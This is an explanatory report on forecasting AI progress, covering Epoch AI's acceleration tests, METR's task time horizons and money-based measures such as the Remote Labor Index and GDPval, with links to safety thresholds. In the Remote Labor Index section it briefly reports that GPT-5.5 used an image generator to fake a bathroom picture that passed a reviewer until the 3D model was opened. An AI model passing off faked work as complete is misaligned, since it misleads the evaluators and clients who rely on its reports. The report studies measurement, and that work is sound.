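In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up after 2023. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to early results, measured the error on later ones, then added another result and repeated the process. It mainly judged the curves by their errors over the following six months.

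For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best forecasts came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. The line for reasoning models was steeper and started higher. But several curves that bend steadily upwards did almost as well. The two-line fit predicts a constant pace from now on, while an exponential curve predicts that each year's gain will be larger than the last.

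All three measures also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

Ho and colleagues had earlier found a break in April 2024, with the yearly gain rising from 0.35 to 0.69 points. In tests on simulated data, their detection method usually flagged a real doubling within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not enough on its own to change a safety plan.

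### The argument about unequal intervals

There is a deeper objection to claims of acceleration, which is that these scales show the order of models but not the distances between them. The argument has four premises:

1. Someone who claims that progress has doubled in speed is comparing distances. The claim requires a point near 160 to represent as much ability as a point near 130.
2. Benchmark results show which model scored higher. The distance between models depends on the curve that researchers assume.
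3. The results don't establish which curve is right.
4. Designers keep changing the benchmarks to suit the newest models, so the measure changes along with what it measures.

If these are true, a bend in the trend could come from the scale instead of from AI.

Epoch AI rejects the conclusion. It describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

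To illustrate the second premise, suppose that three successive models score 50%, 75% and 95% on a test. Progress appears to slow in percentage points, where the gains are 25 and then 20, but to accelerate on the logistic scale, where they are 1.1 and then 1.8.

Ho and colleagues' checks support the third premise. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores equally well. More generally, Bradley-Terry strengths and Elo ratings predict exactly the same win rates, although strength is an exponential function of rating. If a series of models gains 100 Elo points a year, its rating rises steadily while its strength grows by 78% a year. Votes cannot establish which of these is the true pace, however many are collected.

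The fourth premise is plausible, but its effect is harder to measure. Many of the newer benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' data test mathematics, coding and work by AI agents, where reasoning models do especially well. Adding such tests could make the index rise faster even if general ability didn't improve any faster. It could also explain why three measures agree, since all three rely on similar tasks. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML, a coding test, fits this explanation as well as it fits Epoch AI's, which is that developers hadn't trained models for the test's unusual conditions.

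The argument succeeds against precise claims, such as that AI now improves 2.3 times as fast as before. It is less convincing as a reason to think that nothing changed in 2024, because some of the evidence depends only on the order of the scores. OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model in the ECI data scored higher until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Stretching the scale can't change that five-month lead, although a different mix of benchmarks could.

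### Do thresholds need equal intervals?

One reply is that safety decisions don't depend on the distances between scores. A developer who must act when a model passes a certain score only needs that score to separate models that have the dangerous ability from models that lack it. Stretching the scale moves the threshold and the models' scores together, so the same models stay above the threshold.

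This works for judging a finished model if the order is reliable and someone has found the right score, but neither condition is easy to meet. Whether GPT-6 Astra ranks above Fable 5.1 depends on the field, and the 90% interval for Fable 5 is more than six points wide.

To find the right score, forecasters can use models that developers have already assessed. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical cyber threshold and Astra above it. Jaeho Lee gives their scores as 162 and 166, so the threshold might be somewhere between the two. But Fable 5.1 scores 164, and forecasters can't tell from the index which side of the threshold it belongs on. Two models from one company are too few to calibrate a threshold for the whole industry, and the general index may not track cyber ability closely.

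The reply fails when the forecast is of the date a model will reach the threshold. Suppose that the best model's ability rises from 0 to 1 in a year and the threshold is 2. A straight line reaches the threshold in one more year. If another forecaster measures the same models by strength, *e* to the power of ability, the best model rises from 1 to 2.7 and the threshold is 7.4. A straight line on that scale takes another 2.7 years to reach the threshold. The two forecasters agree on which models are above the threshold but disagree on how long they have to prepare.

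Forecasters can choose a scale by checking which one past trends continued on most reliably, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves, even if no scale is the one true one. A straight line has described the ECI well since September 2024, which is a practical reason to extend it, though the break in the trend that year is a reason to allow for another.

On trend, ECI scores rise about 10.6 points in nine months. If the threshold had been 166, Astra's first score, a developer needing nine months to prepare should have started when scores reached 155.4. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025, just below that trigger. GPT-5.3 Codex passed it with 156.2 in February 2026, seven months before Astra's release. A developer who waited for the trigger would therefore have started two months late, even though the trend held.

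## Forecasting task time horizons

Unlike a capability index, a time horizon compares AI models with people, because its unit is the time a skilled person would need for the same work. Decision-makers can therefore relate a time horizon more easily to a threshold about replacing engineers or researchers.

### Timing people and testing models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks that a computer could mark, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes about eight hours.

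Kwa and colleagues then timed skilled people on most of the tasks, using more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no usable times for a task, a researcher estimates its length.

Next, METR gives the same tasks to AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent makes six attempts at every task. Reviewers then look for cheating and check that the model had a large enough computing budget.

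### Fitting the success curve

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, with task length as the measure of difficulty:

success rate = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The log odds of success form a straight line against the logarithm of task length:

log odds = β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)

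The invented model below attempted tasks of four lengths:

| Task length | Success rate | Log odds | Fitted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 90% | 2.20 | 90% |
| 16 minutes | 75% | 1.10 | 74% |
| 64 minutes | 45% | −0.20 | 46% |
| 256 minutes | 20% | −1.39 | 20% |

The best-fitting straight line falls by 0.60 each time the length doubles, and dividing that by ln 2 gives a β of 0.87. The line crosses zero at the 50% horizon, which is 52 minutes. METR's procedure finds the values of *h* and β that make the recorded successes and failures most likely, which gives almost the same answer here. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

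The curve provides horizons at other success rates too. For a success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The invented model's 80% horizon is about 11 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio among real models. If that ratio holds and horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach any given task length at 80% success about eight months after reaching it at 50%.

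The last step is to fit the trend over release dates. In METR's estimates from January 2026, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. That 61-fold rise is 5.9 doublings in 877 days, or one every 148 days. METR's trend line through all the leading models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days.

Kwa and colleagues found a seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 and extrapolated it to forecast that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

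### Longer tasks and faster growth

In January 2026, METR moved to a set of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. The new set changed the horizons of existing models:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
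| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Growth looked faster because the time horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecaster who switched task sets would have seen the doubling time since 2023 shrink by a fifth, mostly because the tasks had changed.

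The longer tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the next model, Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

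METR released results on harder tasks in November. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes this as about a working week, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days. If the doubling time holds, models will reach 167 hours in about nine and a half months, around September 2027, which is more than a year before the earliest date in the original forecast.

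### Work that needs judgement

Both forecasts cover tasks that a computer can score, and such tasks also suit reinforcement learning. Progress may be slower on tasks where feedback comes late or success is hard to define, such as choosing a research direction.

METR's November update therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless saw improvement on work that is hard to score.

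These results suggest that a 27-hour horizon overstates what models can do in research, but they don't show by how much. A count of useful designs can't be extrapolated while it is zero. It could stay at zero for years or rise suddenly, as scores did on ARC-AGI-3.

Earlier evidence on less tidy work was mixed. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. If the pattern in the messiness results continues, models will reach each horizon later on messy work, but the doubling time will be similar. Kwa and colleagues caution that their tests could have missed a slower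 trend on the full range of software engineers' work.

### Errors in the human times

Measurements of a task's length are uncertain. In a research note from March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging the times of four people would reduce the factor of three to about 1.6.

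ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much this matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer.

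The trend in time horizons is steadier than the horizons themselves because many errors affect all models alike. If every task took twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. Such errors would still change the forecast date. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons that are off by a factor of 2.3 move the forecast date for a 40-hour horizon by more than four months either way.

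An error that grows with task length would change the slope as well. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If METR did, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

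### The choice of curve

In its March note, METR also tried other ways of fitting success against task length. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The standard curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When METR changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

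A model's estimated time horizon can drop when it stops failing short tasks, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers. A few failures on short tasks make the curve slope gently, and a gentle slope predicts more successes on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. A forecaster who sees a horizon drop should therefore check the success rates before concluding that the model is worse.

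That month, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. According to the note, the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these analysis choices, often a factor of two in each direction.

The October 2026 paper *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* questions whether equal ratios of human time represent equal steps in difficulty. It refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

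Suppose a model succeeds on 49% of 3-minute tasks and 47% of 30-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is below 3 minutes. If its success rate rises by four percentage points at every length, its horizon moves past 30 minutes. On METR's chart, this small improvement would appear as more than three doublings.

The new curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did. They matter most for models from about 2023 and 2024, whose horizons were in the flat region. Forecasts for the next few years start well above 30 minutes, where the old assumption works better, although there could be another flat region among tasks that take weeks. The paper doesn't dispute the exponential trend in the horizons.

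### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) disputes METR's exponential trend. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and puts the curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

The paper acknowledges that the two fits aren't directly comparable. The S-curve minimises errors in the horizon itself, while METR's line minimises errors in its logarithm. A 14-minute error is about 10% of GPT-5's horizon on the original tasks but more than twice GPT-4's. The S-curve therefore fits the newest models closely, and the earlier doublings have little effect on it.

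The paper also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It models a system's horizon as its basic ability multiplied by its reasoning ability, each following a separate S-curve. When one levels off, the other can keep the horizon growing for a while. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. If this model is right, exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

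METR replies that a logistic curve is a poor choice because growth in horizons has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

Later results count against the single S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its midpoint height. Leading models released around June 2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours on the original tasks, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours on those tasks, and even the lower limit for Opus 4.6 on the newer tasks was above five hours. The argument about breakthroughs is harder to test. Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid doubling in November 2026, but another advance, such as that year's improvement in pretraining, could have come just as the gains from reasoning began to fade.

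### Common misreadings

In a note for METR nine months after the original study, Thomas Kwa listed the conclusions that people wrongly draw from it. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised for four hours, and when models complete a task, they are usually much faster than people.

Kwa also warns against reading the figures too precisely. He couldn't tell whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, a difference of about three months of progress at the latest doubling time. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. He still trusts the long-run slope, because the study's tasks covered a wide enough range of lengths to estimate it well.

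An employer also can't use a 50% horizon to decide which jobs to hand over to a model. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. For the invented model with a 52-minute horizon, the formula gives a 98% horizon of about 36 seconds. That number would be unreliable, since the curve fits poorly at the extremes. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. Nearly all of them would need to be free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

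A 50% success rate can result from very different patterns of failure. Of the tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The pattern matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. If the model had an even chance on every task, ten attempts would almost certainly be enough to solve any one of them, but repeated attempts would have helped GPT-5 mainly with the mixed third.

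The human times come from people who were new to the task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own software. A task that METR counts as two hours might therefore take someone who knows the software 7 to 24 minutes. This matters for thresholds about replacing a developer's own staff, who know their company's code well.

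### One unit, different kinds of work

Hours have a meaning outside any particular test, so METR can add tasks by timing people on them, without the overlapping results needed to link benchmarks in an index. If models later become too good for every old task, hours can still describe new tasks, and readers can understand what 27 hours means without knowing which tasks were in the old set.

Hours measure how much work a task is for people, and the tasks that take people longest aren't always the hardest for AI. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. People recognise buttons and menus almost instantly, so perception adds little to the human time, but a model with poor vision can fail at that step however short the task is. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real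 world at only about two minutes.

In the fields METR has examined, horizons grow exponentially but from different starting points. The gap between software and screen-based work, a factor of 40 to 100, equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If screen-based work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would trail software by 19 to 24 months. At seven months per doubling, it would trail by three to four years. A forecaster concerned with cyberattacks should therefore measure a horizon on cyber tasks instead of using the general one, and check that the time these tasks take humans predicts whether models succeed at them. On one benchmark of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and a model's success rate.

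### Tasks that take weeks

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Asking two people to do each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work, more than all the human attempts in the original study took. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the study's main group of tasks succeeded. At that rate, getting two successful times for each long task could take more than 6,000 hours and, at an assumed $200 an hour, cost more than $1 million. METR can instead estimate how long the tasks would take people, but then the human comparison that gives the unit its meaning depends on a researcher's judgement.

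METR counts work as one long task only if it is coherent and nobody can trivially split it into independent parts. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is therefore a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task, because each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Many projects that last weeks are somewhere between these two. Suppose a 160-hour project divides into 20 pieces of eight hours each, and a model has a 50% chance of completing each piece. Its chance of getting all 20 right the first time is about one in a million. But if someone can check each piece and let the model try again, it needs only about 40 attempts in total on average, assuming the attempts are independent. The same model could be almost useless or fairly reliable on the project, depending on how easily people can divide and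 check the work.

Kwa points out that METR's tasks were self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR could not test which reading was right because it had no tasks with repeated human feedback. Forecasters who give a horizon in weeks should therefore state how much feedback the worker gets and whether several workers could share the task.

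Time horizons may stop being a useful unit for very capable AI. An AI that could do any work a person can, however long it took, would have an infinite horizon. For the horizon to become infinite, its growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point, but forecasters have little data on when or how sharply. According to Kwa, changing one setting for this speed-up in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

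### Using horizons in safety decisions

Time horizons are most relevant to thresholds for automated AI research and, if the tasks are chosen for the purpose, cyberattacks. They are much less relevant to helping a novice make a biological weapon, because METR's tasks don't test what a person could achieve in a laboratory with the model's advice. Even for AI research, the tasks cover programming better than choosing what to study. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also estimates that METR's time horizons far exceed those companies report on their own work.

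Time horizons have no upper limit as a unit, but a given set of tasks can only measure them up to a certain length. Time Horizon 1.1 had no task longer than 30 hours, so it couldn't have confirmed that a model had reached a 40-hour threshold. The harder tasks can measure horizons of at least 27 hours. At the current pace, the best models would exceed the range of a task set reliable up to 80 hours in less than six months. Anyone planning to use horizons over several years has to pay for longer tasks before the current ones saturate.

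Time horizons are harder to game than scores on a public benchmark, because METR runs the tests and kept about 85% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 private. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the scores were legitimate, since the difference came mainly from a few optimisation tasks, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. Even so, a handful of tasks can change a result considerably. Developers can also still train on tasks similar to the private ones.

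Measuring a horizon takes at least one to two weeks. METR sometimes tests models before release, but it publishes results only once a model is public, and it doesn't test every important model. Building new tasks can cause a much longer delay. METR added its last model to the old chart in May 2026 and published the results on harder tasks in November. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have grown about three and a half times in between.

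In the earlier example, with a 40-hour threshold and nine months of preparation, the trigger for starting to prepare was about 7 hours at this pace. Opus 4.6 passed that trigger in February 2026 with an estimate of 12 hours, but its confidence interval began at 5.3 hours. A planner who waited until the whole interval was above 7 hours would have lost some of the nine months needed to prepare. By November, public models had reached 27 hours, and the threshold was only about two months away.

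## Forecasting economic value

Forecasters use money to measure what the result of a task is worth, since the time the task takes a person doesn't establish that. But they use "economic value" to mean three different quantities: AI developers' revenue, the market price of the tasks a model can complete, and AI's effect on national output or employment. These quantities can move in opposite directions, and figures for them become available at different times.

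### How soon each figure appears

Revenue is what customers pay a developer. Companies often annualise it by multiplying the latest month's sales by twelve, so $2 billion in October becomes $24 billion a year. A developer can check its own sales daily, but outsiders have to wait until it publishes a figure. Revenue also does not reflect any internal use of a model in the months before the developer starts selling it.

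Researchers measure the market price of the tasks a model can do by giving it jobs with known prices and adding up the prices of those it completes. They can start as soon as they have access to the model, even before its release. Anthropic's model overview, *Claude Fable 5.2*, includes such a score.

Output and employment figures take the longest to interpret. The US government first estimates a quarter's output about a month after the quarter ends, but isolating AI's contribution is much harder. If AI makes 5% of a country's work 20% more productive, output rises by about 1%. Spread over three years, that adds about a third of a percentage point to yearly growth, which the economy's ordinary ups and downs could easily hide.

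AI's economic effects are easier to see in a single market. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of the freelance platform Upwork by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. They followed 49,610 freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Their working paper, which came out three and a half years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, found that demand fell by about 7% after the release in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, so total spending on freelancers could hide losses in some kinds of work.

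Researchers can get an earlier view by studying a company that adopted AI early. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic was also hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. The results came out in October, only two months later. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy, but the company builds the models and has organised its work around them, so other employers may change later or differently.

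### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The projects include product animations, architectural plans and music. They took the professionals 29 hours on average and cost about $630 on average, with a median of $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

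Mazeika and colleagues also report "dollars earned", the total that people charged for the projects the AI completed. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects and earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1%, but Sonnet earned $1,280 and Grok $858. The automation rate is the better number to extrapolate because a few expensive projects can dominate the dollar total. If Manus had completed one more project, priced at $10,000, its automation rate would have risen by 0.4 points, but its earnings would have been almost seven times as high.

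| Model | Date | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 17.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Extending the year's rise as a straight line gives 90% around February 2028, while extending it in log odds gives August 2027. Neither line fits the past well, because 60% of the rise came with a single model.

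Better elicitation also explains some of the rise. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, a budget of $150 per project and a second agent to criticise the work. But Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% after an earlier round of upgrades, so better elicitation probably doesn't account for most of the rise.

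The center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on older models, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%, then tested it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to discover that it was malformed. The judge still ranked the models in the right order, so forecasters can use it to compare models but not to estimate how much work AI can do. Human evaluation is practical anyway, since three judgements on each of 240 projects take about 137 hours at the original average of 11.4 minutes per judgement.

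### GDPval and SWE-Lancer

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work, covers more occupations than the Remote Labor Index. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. *GDPval* estimates a task's value by multiplying that time by the occupation's median hourly wage, so a seven-hour task at $50 an hour is worth $350. Unlike the prices in the Remote Labor Index, these values are estimates, not amounts that clients paid.

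Other experts then compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which. The usual score is the share of comparisons the AI wins or ties. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, and in April OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Each comparison takes more than an hour, and the study made nine for each of 220 tasks, or about 2,000 hours of expert time per model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. Forecasts of Astra's score therefore could not be checked against those materials.

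Artificial Analysis, an outside company, runs its own version of GDPval on the 220 public tasks and publishes Elo ratings. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points and Fable 5.2 is sixth with 1830, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of projects, almost twice Opus 5.5's 21.3%. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards design, video and audio. A forecast that AI will do a certain share of "valuable work" therefore depends heavily on whose work the researchers collected.

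Scores on these tests can also rise well before businesses benefit. Suppose a task takes a worker seven hours, checking the AI's attempt takes one hour, and the worker starts again if the attempt is no good. With a success rate of *w*:

expected time = 1 + 7 × (1 − *w*)

At a success rate of 10%, the worker needs 7.3 hours and would do better without AI. The break-even point is about 14%, and at 85% the worker needs only about two hours. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated savings in a similar way, but only trials with real workers can measure actual savings.

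Real jobs also involve more than the tests cover. Brand and Burnham note that the test tasks are self-contained and that the AI gets a single set of instructions, with no discussion or feedback. They expect AI that scores highly to change jobs before it replaces them entirely, with people delegating and checking more. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores.

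SWE-Lancer, another OpenAI benchmark, uses prices that clients paid. It contains more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in total, ranging from small bug fixes to features priced at up to $32,000. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 26.2% of the programming jobs and chose correctly in 44.9% of the management tasks, which involve picking the best technical proposal. Together, the completed jobs and correct choices were worth about $403,000.

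On SWE-Lancer, the set of paid software jobs mentioned earlier, a job's price didn't predict whether models could complete it, and Thomas Kwa of METR still doesn't know why. The Remote Labor Index similarly shows that models succeed no less often on projects that take people longer. In mid-2026, models could finish hours of coding or digital art in minutes but still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A forecaster who knows that a model can earn $400,000 on SWE-Lancer therefore can't tell from that total which jobs it will learn to do next.

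### The case for money

Prices let forecasters combine very different kinds of work in one measure. An average of test scores counts a logo and a set of building plans equally unless someone chooses weights. Prices provide weights that clients have already agreed to. Revenue also has no maximum, so forecasters can track it long after models have saturated today's benchmarks.

Revenue is hard to fake for long, unlike a benchmark score, because customers who pay every month will eventually stop paying for a model that can't do their work. Over a few months, a developer could still inflate sales by offering discounts for early payment or by investing in a customer that spends the money on the developer's models. A forecast based on a full year of audited revenue is therefore harder to manipulate than one based on a single month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

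### How price cuts can hide progress

Developers have been lowering prices while their models improve. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, and $8 and $40 for the much stronger Fable 5.2. OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

The cost of a completed task can fall faster than the price of a token, because a better model may need fewer tokens and fewer attempts. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) found that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on that index at about 15% of the cost per task.

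Suppose a developer replaces its model with a better one and cuts the price of a task from $10 to $3:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test projects completed | 18% | 41% |
| Price per task | $10 | $3 |
| Tasks sold each month | 1 million | 3 million |
| Monthly revenue | $10 million | $9 million |

The new model completes more than twice as many test projects, and customers give it three times as much work. Revenue still falls by 10%, so someone who watched only revenue could conclude that progress had stopped. Revenue would have grown only if customers had bought more than 3.3 times as many tasks.

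Mazeika and colleagues avoid this problem by valuing each project at what the professional charged. They also report "autoflation", the percentage fall in the cost of completing all the projects when the cheapest capable worker, human or AI, does each one. Suppose freelancers charge $100, $300 and $600 for three projects, and an AI can do the first two for $10 and $50. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $660, which is autoflation of 34%. If the AI's price then halves, autoflation rises to 37% although the AI can't do anything new. Dollars earned stays at $400, so readers can use the two measures together to distinguish cheaper AI from more capable AI.

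This works only if human prices stay fixed. If competition from AI forced freelancers to cut the price of the $300 project to $60, the AI's work would be worth $160 at the new prices instead of $400, with no change in its ability. A forecast of the value of work that AI can do should therefore specify which year's prices it uses.

### Sales without new ability, and ability without sales

Revenue also depends on whether a developer can supply the model and is legally allowed to sell it. Customers temporarily lost access to Claude Fable 5 in 2026, which would have reduced its sales without making it less capable. A shortage of chips could have the same effect. Sales can also rise for years after a model's release, as businesses reorganise their work to use it.

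The more serious problem for safety is that a dangerous ability may earn nothing. In tests without production safeguards, GPT-6 Astra could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in well-protected web browsers. The version that OpenAI released in September refused even to write exploits that demonstrate a vulnerability, so the ability that put Astra over the Critical threshold earned almost nothing on its own at launch. Help with biological weapons has no legal market. A company whose model greatly speeds up AI research may keep it for its own researchers, in which case the ability would add nothing to revenue until their work produced something to sell.

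### Which safety decisions money can inform

The three quantities do very differently on the four tests for a unit:

| Test | Developers' revenue | Priced tasks | Output and employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the dangerous ability | Weakly | Only if the tasks require that ability | Weakly |
| Can distinguish stronger models | No ceiling, but prices blur the differences | Remote Labor Index: yes; GDPval: not for much longer | No ceiling, but can't single out a model |
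| Hard to game | Over a year or more | If the tasks stay private and people judge the work | Yes |
| Available in time | Only after release | Before release | Often years late |

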